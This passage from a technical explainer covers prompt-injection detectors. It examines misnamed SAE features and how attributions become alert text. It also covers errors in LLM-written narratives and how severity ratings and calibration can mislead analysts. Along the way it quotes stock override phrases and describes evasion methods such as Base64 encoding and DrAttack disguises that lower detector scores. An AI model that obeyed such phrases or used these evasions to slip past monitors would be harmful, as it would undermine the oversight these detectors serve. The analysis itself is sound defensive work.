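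It isn't clear whether the problem is the detector or the feature's name. If the "Non-English/encoding" feature tracks only foreign or encoded text, the detector is reacting to something irrelevant and needs retraining. If the feature also responds to something else, such as the way messages end, the name is wrong and the detector may be fine. The feature's activation of 6.09 is by far the largest in the table, but that alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

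The features alone also don't identify which part of the prompt they came from. They all describe a single token at the end of the message, so quoting a passage as evidence would require another step, such as deleting phrases and measuring how each feature's activation changes. Fomin describes the contributions as indicative rather than exhaustive, and separately proposes discounting features whose weights depend on one training dataset.

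### How a feature gets the wrong name

Fomin named the features by summarising the texts that activate each one most strongly, as collected on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features. Other projects have a language model write the names. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows the model ten documents that activate a feature and ten that don't, marks the activating words and asks what they share. Its instructions tell the model to discount activations on the end-of-turn token, which is the token Fomin's detector reads. Fomin didn't use those instructions, but they show how a name can describe what a feature does mid-text while the detector relies on what it does at the end.

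A feature can also be named for a function when it responds to words associated with that function. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a feature that is active when a model breaks a problem into parts, and that would be easy to label "reasoning". The feature responded to words such as "cube", "category" and "accurately", and did so just as strongly when they appeared in plain descriptions of objects. Similarly, a feature called "Ignore safety" could respond to the vocabulary of safety rules, and so also to a company's harmless safety manual.

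The usual check on a feature's name is whether it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a warning from the OpenAI researchers who developed the approach that this check can't distinguish what a feature responds to from something that tends to occur alongside it. A name that scores well may therefore fail when the data change, and attackers change the data on purpose. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) adds that an accurate name may fit many features at once. Fomin's table has two roleplay features with weights of 9.84 and 2.88, and a signal labeled only "roleplay" wouldn't show which one was active.

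There are few figures on how often automatic names are wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained a model to describe features and had another model compare its descriptions with the existing automatic names. Of the descriptions that got the lowest mark, 43.5 percent did so because the automatic name was poor, and 27 percent because the trained model was wrong. These percentages cover only the lowest-marked descriptions, so they don't measure how often automatic names are poor overall.

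### What named features cost in accuracy

Fomin tested detectors built on SAE features and on raw activations, each on datasets it had not seen in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the raw activations reached an AUC of 0.912 and the SAE features 0.838. The raw detector used a later layer than the SAE, but raw activations from the SAE's layer did just as well in overall accuracy, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap. Fomin also cites a comparison across 113 classification tasks in which probes on SAE features did worse in 98 percent of settings.

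On Llama-3.1-8B, overall accuracy fell from 81.8 percent with the raw detector to 74.5 percent with the SAE detector. Roughly 5 of the 7 points lost came from a single dataset, BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables. On BIPIA, the raw detector was right 63.1 percent of the time and the SAE detector 26.1 percent. The difference was under 1.5 points on six of the other sixteen datasets, and the SAE detector did better on some.

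The order was reversed on Gemma-3-27B, where the SAE features reached 76.2 percent accuracy and the raw activations 68.3 percent. In a partial test on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the raw activations were again more accurate, at 83.0 percent compared with 81.2 percent. Using named features can therefore lower accuracy a lot, very little or not at all. To find out which, a developer has to train both detectors and test them on the kind of attack they need to detect.

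## How are attributions turned into readable signals, and do the words help the reader?

A system typically turns attributions into signals by keeping the largest ones, grouping those that belong together, matching each group to a named reason, stating whether the group raised or lowered the score, and writing a sentence. Each step loses information, so accurate attributions can still produce misleading signals.

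Most of the evidence below comes from models that use tabular data, such as bank records or network logs, where every column already has a name. It covers how attributions are explained to readers, but not the harder step of tracing an embedding back to the text.

### From a list of numbers to a sentence

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Singapore bank OCBC, describes a complete pipeline for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. The classifier uses 280 features, and for each customer the pipeline keeps the ten with the largest absolute SHAP values. Keeping only ten can leave out much of the attribution. Across 400 customers, the 15 features with the largest average effect accounted for only about 46 percent of the total absolute SHAP value. The ten chosen for any one customer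 could account for more or less than that.

In text, the cut can remove the main reason altogether, because attributions usually come word by word. Suppose the toy email has short attack phrases and a long footer, and each phrase's points are spread evenly over its words:

| Part of the email | Words | Points per word | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override phrase | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| File request | 5 | 0.20 | 1 |
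| Footer | 40 | 0.10 | 4 |

The nine words of the attack phrases have the nine largest attributions, so a list of the top nine words omits the footer, although the footer contributed twice as much as both phrases together. A system that groups words into phrases before ranking them avoids this mistake.

Adding up attributions by group can be misleading. If an attacker writes an override phrase twice, removing either copy alone doesn't change the score, so each copy gets 0 points and the total misses the phrase. To detect its effect, the system has to remove both copies together. Opposite effects also cancel, so a group with two features worth +3 and −3 appears to have no effect. In the money-mule pipeline, the five feature groups have 378 members in total because some of the 280 features belong to several groups, so reporting points per group would count those features more than once.

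Next, the system looks up each group in a catalogue of named signals. With text, it needs a way to decide that "disregard your earlier instructions" belongs under "attempt to override instructions". That takes a keyword list or a second classifier, either of which can be wrong. Suppose this part works perfectly in the toy detector, but the catalogue has entries only for the override phrase and the file request. The analyst sees:

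> Attempt to override instructions. Raised the score.
>
> Request to send a file to an outside address. Raised the score.

Both signals accurately describe the email, and both phrases raised the score. But together the phrases account for 2 of the 6 points, and the analyst has no way of knowing that.

Real catalogues probably have this kind of gap too, because the people who write them list the attacks they know about. They won't write an entry for a quirk of the training data that they haven't noticed, and if they had noticed it, they would probably have fixed the data. The catalogue therefore tends to leave out the reasons that would reveal a faulty detector.

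Grading the output can introduce a similar filter. Evaluators of the money-mule pipeline graded each explanation partly on whether its warnings matched recognised patterns of mule behaviour, so an explanation that correctly reported a reason outside those patterns would lose marks. They also graded completeness partly on whether the explanation covered unusually high values, but a value can be unusual without having much effect on the model's score.

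A feature that lowered the score can still be among the ten largest attributions, so its direction is easy to lose. Zhang and colleagues give each feature's direction to the language model that writes the explanation, but they ask the model for "red flags", which leaves no obvious place for reassuring evidence. People also get directions wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that low transaction activity pushed SHAP values below zero, which on their chart means lower risk, yet they conclude the reverse, that inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule.

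A sentence written from an attribution usually omits the amount, so "raised the score" can mean by 1 point or by 4. It also usually omits the baseline, and it often adds a cause that the attribution doesn't contain. For example, an attribution can show that five open accounts raised a customer's score. If the sentence continues "which could indicate an attempt to hide illicit funds", the person or model that wrote it added that explanation.

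### Showing the unexplained share

A simple remedy for the gap in the catalogue would be to print how much of the score the signals leave out:

unexplained share = points not covered by any signal / all points

In the toy example this is 4/6, or 67 percent. The alert could then read:

> An attempt to override instructions raised the score by 1 of 6 points, and a request to send a file to an outside address raised it by another 1. The other 4 points came from the last 40 words of the message and had no matching signal.

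The last line shows the analyst where to look, although it doesn't name the footer. An analyst who finds an ordinary mailing-list footer there has good reason to doubt the detector, even though the alert is correct.

The calculation needs attributions that add up to a known total, which those made by removing one word at a time generally don't. When some features lower the score, the system should report the missing upward and downward points separately. In Fomin's flagged prompt, the final logit was far smaller than the upward and downward sums that produced it, so a share of the net total would be meaningless.

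Even then, the unexplained share depends on the baseline. With the harmless newsletter as the baseline, the footer gets 0 points, so the share drops from 67 percent to zero. A developer could also lower it by adding a vague entry to the catalogue, such as "other suspicious content". The share is useful only if the alert states the baseline and the catalogue's entries are specific.

### Templates and parallel rules

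The sentence itself can come from a template, a set of pattern rules or a language model.

A template is a prewritten sentence with slots for the evidence, direction and amount. Software copies the numbers into the slots, so it doesn't misquote them, and a developer can check every possible sentence before release. Zhang and colleagues contrast a raw entry, "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34", with a readable one about a sudden spike in inflows compared with the account's longer-term baseline. A template could also produce the readable version, but someone would have to do the tedious work of writing 1,120 sentences, four for each of 280 features, to cover high and low values that raise or lower the score.

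Templates repeat any mistake in the catalogue. If Fomin's "Non-English/encoding" feature is misnamed, every alert that uses the feature will include the wrong name in a well-formed sentence.

Pattern rules look similar on screen, but they produce a score by adding fixed weights. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* gives a full rule set. Its weights for rule families include 3.6 for an attempt to override instructions, 3.1 for text that imitates a system message, 2.8 for evasion such as encoding, and 1.2 for assigning the chatbot a new role. Combinations add more, and signs of a harmless context, such as a class discussion of prompt injection, can subtract points. One test prompt tells the model to ignore all previous instructions, encrypt a secret word into base64 and send the output. It gets 3.6 for the override, 2.8 for the encoding and 2.0 for the combination, for a total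 of 8.4, and the software records which rules fired.

This log faithfully explains the score of 8.4. It would not explain an embedding classifier's separate score for the same prompt, because the classifier doesn't use the rules. The two scores can also differ widely. Another test prompt asks for the next steps to escalate privileges with a known exploit "and hide evidence". The rules give it only 0.9 points, all for a harmful term. If an embedding detector gave that prompt a very high score, the analyst would see a serious alert with one weak reason next to it.

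If the developer feeds the rules into the final decision, they become part of its explanation, but they may account for little of the decision. In the same study, a frozen encoder with logistic regression reached a macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that counts both classes equally) of 0.830 on familiar data and 0.717 on one set of unfamiliar data. Letting the rules veto uncertain decisions left both results unchanged to four decimal places, and letting them boost uncertain scores raised the results to 0.843 and 0.726. Adding the rules to RoBERTa, a stronger fine-tuned model, left its macro-F1 on familiar data unchanged at 0.954. Macro-F1 doesn't measure the rules' influence on individual scores, but these results suggest that the rules rarely changed the outcome. If so, an alert that listed only the fired rules would leave most of the combined score unexplained.

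### Narration by a language model

A language model can write smoother text than a template and combine several attributions into one explanation. The money-mule pipeline gives the model each feature's name, value, SHAP value and direction, along with the customer's overall score. The model's instructions are to cite only the ten selected features, avoid speculation and name the features behind each red flag.

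Zhang and colleagues tested three openly available models on 20 alerts. Evaluators graded each text from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. For factual accuracy, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 4.20, Qwen3-Next-80B 3.65 and Gemma-3-27B 2.55. The most common errors were exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread ratios of incoming to outgoing money. GPT-OSS-120B, which the bank put into production, scored only 2.90 for completeness. All 20 alerts were for confirmed mules, so the test didn't cover what the models write when the classifier flags an innocent customer.

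In one published narrative, the language model wrote that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggested that someone may be using established accounts for illicit purposes. The classifier's most influential feature overall was the number of days since the customer's birth, so the model may well have mistaken a customer aged 32 for a business relationship of 32 years. The analyst confirmed that the customer was a real mule, so the outcome gave nobody a reason to look for the mistake.

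In *eX-NIDS*, Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) use no attributions. They give a language model the record of a network connection, tell it that an intrusion detector flagged the connection as malicious, and ask why. The model gets no information about how the detector reached its decision, so it would write the same kind of explanation whichever detector raised the alert.

The researchers sorted the wrong explanations into three types. Some cited values that were missing from the record or didn't match it. Others were wrong about what a column meant. The rest quoted a value correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. For example, Llama 3 called port 54611 unusual, although computers routinely use such ports for outgoing connections.

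Two experts then checked explanations of 50 malicious connections. Given only the connection record, GPT-4 used the feature values properly in 96 percent of its explanations and Llama 3 in 84 percent. Both reached 100 percent when Houssel and colleagues added column definitions, protocol names, and the location, reputation and past connections of the IP addresses. The share of explanations with only valid arguments rose from 40 to 80 percent for GPT-4, but only from 26 to 36 percent for Llama 3. Even with the added information, 64 percent of Llama 3's explanations contained at least one invalid argument, although all of them used the feature values properly.

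The added background also made the explanations less closely tied to how the detector reached its result. In the published example, GPT-4 starts with the source address's history of password-guessing attempts, which is useful to an analyst deciding whether the alert is correct. But Houssel and colleagues point out that an address's bad reputation may not have directly affected what the detector flagged as anomalous. The 80 percent figure is the share of explanations that were sound network analysis, and the detector could have flagged all 50 connections for other reasons.

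In *HiFi-XAI*, Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues (2026) compute attributions with a variant of Shapley values designed for correlated features. They give the top ten to Gemma 2B, a small language model that they trained on descriptions of attacks. They compared 100 of its texts with ones people wrote from the same data. The model's texts scored 0.91 for overlapping word sequences (ROUGE-L) and 0.99 for similarity of meaning (BERTScore), where 1 is a perfect match.

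High similarity to the reference shows that the model writes what a person would write, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The example training record contains the attack's name, its purpose and the top features, but not their attributions, so a text can match the reference closely by describing the attack well. One sample output reads "Denial-of-Service (DoS) or reconnaissance scan", which covers two different kinds of attack, and includes no feature values that an analyst could check.

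### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured directly how well narratives match the attributions behind them. They trained classifiers on four public datasets about loans, jobs, school results and law school, and picked 100 people from each who had received an unfavourable decision. Five language models then explained each decision from the three features with the largest SHAP values. The study recorded how often a narrative gave the right value for a feature, the right direction (sign) and the right order of importance (rank):

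| Language model | Value correct | Sign correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

All five models copied values well, but they differed more on direction. With three features per narrative, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a direction wrong about once in 24 narratives, whereas GPT-4o mini did so nearly once per narrative. Another language model extracted the claims from the narratives, and a manual check found its extraction fully correct for 94 of 100, so small differences between the five models mean little.

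In 86 percent of the sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most frequent kind of error a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour in every case. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, replacing the numbers in its prompt with the general explanation that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

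Language models also made up reasons when the attributions contained none. The classifier flagged a third of the students as likely to fail even though their top three features all pointed towards passing. Two of the language models described some of these strengths as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past. Some narratives also listed a student's poor health as a reason, even though the prompt stated that the classifier hadn't used health.

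A language model could make similar errors when explaining security alerts. If the classifier's largest attribution belongs to a mailing-list footer, a model that has to explain why the email is dangerous may write that the unsubscribe link looks like phishing. That explanation would correctly report that the footer pushed the classifier toward a threat verdict, but give the wrong reason. If the model sees the whole email, it could also cite suspicious content that the classifier ignored. This is an inference from the pattern of errors in the four datasets, none of which concerns security, so the error rates could differ for threat detectors.

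A better model helps. The two small models presented 51 to 59 percent of favourable features as reasons against the person, compared with 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may do even better. But organisations that can't send sensitive data to an outside provider often have to run a smaller model themselves, and a security team that handles private emails could easily be in that position.

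### A perfect account of the wrong numbers

These accuracy figures measure how well a narrative matches the SHAP values, so a narrative can score perfectly and still be unfaithful to the detector if those values are wrong.

Suppose a faulty attribution tool gives the toy email's override phrase 4 points, the file request 1 and the footer 1. A language model then writes that the attempt to override instructions contributed most, with 4 of 6 points. By the study's standard, that sentence has the correct value, direction and rank. But deleting the override phrase lowers the logit by only 1, and the footer was the main reason for the alert. The unexplained share wouldn't reveal the error either, because the faulty attributions still add up to 6 and the share would be a low 17 percent.

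Awasthi and colleagues describe this problem as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that a fluent language model turns poor attributions into a well-written but misleading account. Good prose may make the errors harder to notice than they would be in a chart, where strange numbers stand out. Better prompts can't fix this, because the language model has no access to the correct values.

### Do readers decide better?

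Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether good narratives lead to better decisions. Their classifier's counterpart was a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned its SHAP values into short explanations, and the same two models then acted as readers. Across five experiments and 60 forecasts, they made 2,730 judgments:

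| Task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, with a placebo group | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast changes with its inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

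None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. The placebo was a narrative about a different week, and readers did about as well with it as with the correct narrative.

The narratives also raised readers' confidence, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The claim that any fluent text makes readers more confident rests mainly on the placebo experiment, where average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the right narrative and to 3.90 with the wrong one. The second increase just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the SHAP values and accuracy figures had no significant effect on confidence.

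The clearest result is that readers who saw the narratives caught only half as many unreliable forecasts as readers who did not. Lukassen and colleagues produced these forecasts by feeding the model unrealistic data, with low past consumption in cold weeks and high consumption in warm ones. The narratives accurately described the SHAP values for the false data and made the forecasts sound sensible.

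The share of reliable forecasts that readers wrongly rejected also fell, from 5 to 1.7 percent. The narratives seem to have made readers less willing to object to any forecast, rather than less able to tell good forecasts from bad. A security team might therefore challenge the detector less often when its input is unlike its training data.

These results may not apply to people. The readers were language models, which can take in a table of SHAP values more easily than most people can. In most of the comparisons, they already had the numbers that the narrative put into words, so the narrative could add little. A human analyst who can't make sense of the table might gain much more from the narrative. But Lukassen and colleagues suggest that people may be more easily swayed by fluent text than the models were. Their experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

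### What happens with human readers

The evidence from human readers is more favourable, but much of it measures understanding or satisfaction instead of decisions. Houssel and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ziems and colleagues of an intrusion detector based on a decision tree. Readers given a language model's explanations scored 39.5 percent higher on a quiz about the tree's decisions than readers given rule-based ones. This is evidence that better wording can help people understand a detector, but a decision tree is an easy case because its path to a decision is a list of readable tests. Houssel and colleagues also object that the study didn't rigorously check whether the explanations were correct.

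An early version of the money-mule pipeline showed analysts charts of SHAP values, which they found slow to interpret. After the bank added narratives, the analysts reported that they needed less effort to assess an alert and that the narratives "draw attention to specific non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor". This feedback favours narratives, but it came from only three analysts, and the paper reports no measured comparison of their decisions with and without narratives.

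It does report that the share of alerts that analysts confirmed as real mules rose from 61 to 89 percent. This compares the new classifier with the old rule-based system, so it is weak evidence of whether the narratives help. The narratives may even have inflated the figure, because the analysts could see them when confirming alerts, and a persuasive text might have made them readier to agree. Their verdicts also become training data for the classifier, so any such effect could carry over into later versions.

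Bhusal and colleagues interviewed security experts about existing explanation methods and concluded that the methods' usability was very poor. The experts' assessments suggested that explanations need to fit better with what experts know. A developer could achieve this by improving the detector or by hiding reasons that experts would find odd, but only improving the detector would make the signals more trustworthy. Lukassen and colleagues cite two 2021 studies of explanations without narratives. Jesus and colleagues found that people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations were less accurate than people who saw only the raw data. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations and didn't improve the joint performance of person and machine.

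These findings are compatible, because clear wording can help an analyst understand what the attributions contain and also make a wrong alert easier to accept. Lukassen and colleagues suggest keeping warnings out of the narrative, where fluent prose could make them seem less serious. They would put a separate notice before the explanation, saying that the input is unlike the training data. The unexplained share could go in the same place, so that an analyst would learn that 4 of the 6 points have no signal before reading two convincing sentences about the other 2.

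## What does a severity rating measure?

The first example signal for the toy email ended with "Severity: high". A reader could take this to mean that the email is very likely an attack, that such an attack would do great damage, that the override phrase raised the score the most, or that someone should deal with the email at once. An email can be high on one of these and low on the others.

### Four quantities behind one label

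A developer can estimate *p*, the probability that the text is a threat, by checking how often messages with the same detector score turn out to be attacks.

The harm, *h*, is the expected loss if the text is a threat. It depends on both the text and the system under attack. A request to send a file to an outside address can do little harm to a chatbot that has no access to files, so only someone who knows the system can estimate the loss.

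The contribution is the signal's attribution. For the override phrase, this is 1 of the email's 6 points. The contribution describes the detector, so it would be the same even if the email turned out to be harmless.

The urgency is the cost of waiting:

urgency = *p* × (loss if someone responds later − loss if someone responds now)

If a mail filter has already quarantined the email, the two losses are nearly equal and the urgency is close to zero, however harmful the attack would have been.

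Two invented alerts show how far these quantities can diverge:

| Alert | Probability | Harm | Expected loss, *p* × *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prank on a public chatbot | 0.90 | $100 | $90 |
| Theft of a customer database | 0.05 | $100,000 | $5,000 |

A tool that rates alerts by probability would label the prank critical and the theft low, while a tool that rates them by harm would do the reverse. If both tools feed a single queue that analysts sort by severity, an alert's place depends partly on which tool raised it. Sorting by expected loss puts the theft first, but the prank is more urgent if a firewall has already blocked the theft.

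### What security standards mean by severity

The best-known severity scale in computer security, the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), or CVSS, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports incident response teams, built the current version by grouping about 15 million combinations of characteristics into 270 sets and asking experts to compare them. It then ordered the sets by severity and asked experts where to draw the boundaries between the labels.

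The characteristics cover how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow, so CVSS mostly measures harm. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) page *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The scale also doesn't account for the chance that a reported flaw doesn't exist, whereas a threat detector estimates the probability that a threat is present. A developer can multiply that probability by ten and look up the CVSS label, but the label then reflects how likely the threat is rather than how severe it would be.

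Even within CVSS, a severity label is hard to interpret without the version and inputs behind it. A score of 9.5 was "high" in version 2 and is "critical" in versions 3 and 4. If a software vendor announces a flaw without details, NVD assumes the worst and scores it 10.0, so "critical" can mean that a flaw is known to be severe or that almost nothing is known about it. FIRST reduces the confusion by requiring anyone who publishes a score to publish the inputs too. It also lets vendors add an urgency rating of red, amber, green or clear, which does not affect the score.

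Standards for recording security alerts make similar distinctions, but less clearly. *Data Security Finding* is part of the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a shared format that lets security tools exchange records. It defines severity as the effort and expense needed to manage and resolve an event, which is not one of the four quantities above. The same definition also associates higher numbers with higher impact. OCSF describes the individual levels mostly in terms of urgency, with "high" meaning that someone must act immediately.

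The format has other fields for three of the four quantities. Confidence is the accuracy of the rule that produced the finding, impact is the size of the harm, and priority is the urgency. But severity is required, confidence and priority are only recommended, and impact is optional, so a tool can follow the standard while giving the analyst only a severity label. Detection Finding is the record type that best fits a threat detector, and documentation from Tenzir, a security data company, also lists severity and confidence as separate fields in that type.

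AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses a format that rates confidence and the importance of the affected resources separately, each from 0 to 100. Its example of low confidence is an alert that reports data theft based on unusual network traffic, when nobody has verified that any data left. A single number would not show the analyst both that the theft is unverified and that it could be very harmful if it happened.

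### Cutting the score into bands

The simplest way to produce a severity rating is to divide the detector's score into bands. If the bands use the CVSS boundaries divided by ten, the toy email's score of 0.95 is rated "critical" and the harmless newsletter's 0.73 is rated "high". At best, such a rating measures the probability that a message is an attack, and it does so only if the detector is calibrated. In a calibrated detector, about 80 percent of the messages with a score near 0.8 are attacks, and likewise for other scores.

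A developer can check this with a reliability table, which sorts labelled test messages by score and compares each band's average score with its share of attacks. Here is one for an invented detector and 1,000 messages:

| Label | Score | Messages | Average score | Attacks | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 0.40 | 500 | 0.10 | 50 | 10% |
| Medium | 0.40 to 0.69 | 100 | 0.55 | 40 | 40% |
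| High | 0.70 to 0.89 | 150 | 0.80 | 90 | 60% |
| Critical | 0.90 or more | 250 | 0.96 | 200 | 80% |

The detector is accurate about its low scores but overconfident about the rest. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each band by its number of messages:

0.50 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.085

The developer can correct the overconfidence by fitting a curve that converts scores into observed shares. A curve that always rises keeps the messages in the same order, so a false alarm that ranked above a real attack still ranks above it.

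The correction also holds only for the mix of messages in the test. If the toy detector is calibrated on data in which half the messages are attacks, a logit of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 that the email is an attack. If only one message in 1,000 is an attack in real traffic, the odds shrink by a factor of 999, to about 1 to 50, and the email's score of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of about 2 percent. This conversion assumes that attacks and harmless messages each look the same as they did in the test, but attackers have every reason to make their messages look different. The mix matters for Reflex-Guard, the embedding detector described earlier, because Ahmed and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts.

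### Why most "high" alerts can be false

The rarity of attacks is also why fewer than one in fifty of Reflex-Guard's alerts would be correct in the earlier estimate. A detector with far fewer false alarms still has the problem. Suppose it catches 95 percent of threats and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless messages, and one message in 1,000 is again a threat. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are threats and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless messages. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real, or about 9 percent. In general, if *r* is the share of threats in the traffic, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

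share of alerts that are real = *r* × *d* / (*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

Better detection would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 100 threats, 91 percent of the alerts would still be false. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to just under 0.1 percent.

Labelling all 1,094 alerts "high" doesn't change these numbers. A label helps only if it separates real alerts from false ones. If the system rated 60 of the real alerts and 40 of the false ones "critical", 60 percent of critical alerts would be real, compared with 3.5 percent of the others. A label based on probability should produce a difference like that, but one based on harm might not, because harmless messages can resemble very damaging attacks as easily as minor ones.

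Published accuracy figures can make alerts look more reliable than they would be in use, because many test sets contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Alshammari and Alsaleh (2026), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems*, tested a detector on 900 attacks and 200 benign prompts. They reported that it caught 81 percent of the attacks and that 97.1 percent of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply that it flagged about 22 of the 200 benign prompts, or 11 percent. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a detector with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be correct in only 0.7 percent of its alerts. This detector uses hand-written rules and records of each interaction, such as response times, instead of text embeddings, but the same calculation applies to any detector.

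### Real attacks with low scores

Bands also fail in the opposite direction, by giving real attacks a low rating. Ahmed and colleagues tested Reflex-Guard's best classifier head on three families of attack that were absent from its training data. The label column below is not theirs, and applies the CVSS boundaries, divided by ten, to the average score:

| Attack family | Prompts | Average score | Label by score | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 |
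|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 60 | 0.79 | High | 100% | 100% |
| Base64 | 100 | 0.63 | Medium | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack | 60 | 0.05 | Low | 0% | 100% |

The DrAttack prompts are disguised harmful requests, and a successful disguise lowers the score without making the request any less harmful. The Base64 results show this most clearly because the same attacks were scored with and without Reflex-Guard's decoding step. The average score was 0.63 with decoding and 0.09 without it, and the detector caught only 7 percent of the attacks without decoding. Removing the step would therefore lower the rating from medium to low, although the attacks would do the same damage if they succeeded.

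Ahmed and colleagues propose keeping the general threshold at 0.25 and using 0.03 for prompts whose structure resembles DrAttack. These thresholds could work for raising alerts, but not for rating severity. An analyst would receive a caught DrAttack prompt with a score of about 0.05, and a label based on that score would mark the prompt as negligible.

The evidence for the lower threshold is also shaky. Ahmed and colleagues write that most DrAttack scores lie between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss most of them. But they also report that the detector catches 75 percent of these prompts at a threshold of 0.04, 58 percent at 0.05, 33 percent at 0.06 and none at 0.07. These catch rates imply that the scores lie between 0.03 and 0.07 and average about 0.05, so the range of 0.019 to 0.023 is probably wrong.

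The claim that the lower threshold causes no false alarms is harder to defend. It relies on the reported finding that no benign test prompt scored above 0.027, but as noted earlier, that finding conflicts with the precision reported at 0.25. If the detector raises false alarms at 0.25, it must raise at least as many at 0.03. Ahmed and colleagues also appear to have chosen 0.03 using the same 60 prompts on which they report perfect detection, so new attacks from the same family could score below that threshold.

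### A fixed severity for each catalogue entry

Another option is to give each entry in the signal catalogue a fixed severity. *prompt-shield*, an open-source tool for screening prompts, does this for nearly all of its 33 input detectors. It rates data exfiltration and attempts to extract the system prompt as critical, instruction override as high, task deflection as medium, and an academic or research pretext as low. The tool reports a separate overall risk score, which is 0.95 for an example prompt that tries to override instructions and reveal the system prompt.

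People who know about attacks can set fixed ratings in advance, anyone can inspect them, and rewording an attack doesn't change its rating as long as the tool still recognises it. Fixed ratings are best read as rough estimates of harm. But they can't reflect the system under attack, so a request for a file gets the same rating whether or not the chatbot can open files. CVSS addresses this by letting the organisation that uses the software adjust the vendor's rating for its own environment.

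Fixed severity ratings work worst for a general-purpose classifier. One of prompt-shield's 33 detectors is a neural network that looks for attacks by their meaning, and its severity rating is always high. The rating is the same whether the attack is a prank or a theft, and whether the network's confidence score is near its maximum or just over the threshold, so an analyst learns little from it except that this detector raised the alert.

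A catalogue rating can also mislead when it appears next to an attribution. Suppose the toy detector's catalogue rates override attempts as critical. The alert would read "Attempt to override instructions. Raised the score. Severity: critical." The override phrase did raise the score, and the rating matches the catalogue, but many readers will conclude that the phrase was the main reason for the alert, even though it supplied only one sixth of the points.

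### Rating a signal by its attribution

A developer could avoid that mistake by basing the rating on the size of the attribution, so that the override phrase's 1 point earns a lower label than the footer's 4. The rating would then measure contribution. A common-sense way to make attributions comparable across alerts is to rescale them to add up to 100 percent:

share of signal *i* = |attribution *i*| / sum of all |attributions|

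Unfortunately, this throws away the size of the total. Suppose the operator lowers the toy detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 in the hope of catching disguised attacks. A message with only the override phrase, which scores 0.12, now triggers an alert. It is 1 point above an empty message, and the override phrase supplies all of it:

| Message | Score | Points from override phrase | Total points | Share |
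|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override phrase only | 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Toy email | 0.95 | 1 | 6 | 17% |

If the system rates any share above 75 percent as critical, it will label the override phrase critical in the weak alert and low in the strong one, even though the phrase added 1 point to both. Short messages are especially prone to this because the total is split among few phrases.

The share also depends on the baseline, and rises from 17 to 50 percent if the email is compared with the harmless newsletter. A list like Fomin's top ten shows only what raised the score, and if its values were rescaled to percentages, they would add up to 100 however low the final score was.

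Reporting points instead of percentages solves the problem of scale, provided the alert also gives the final score and the baseline. But points still don't measure harm. A footer that adds 4 points would get the highest rating in the email, which is correct if the rating measures only contribution to the score.

### A trained severity output

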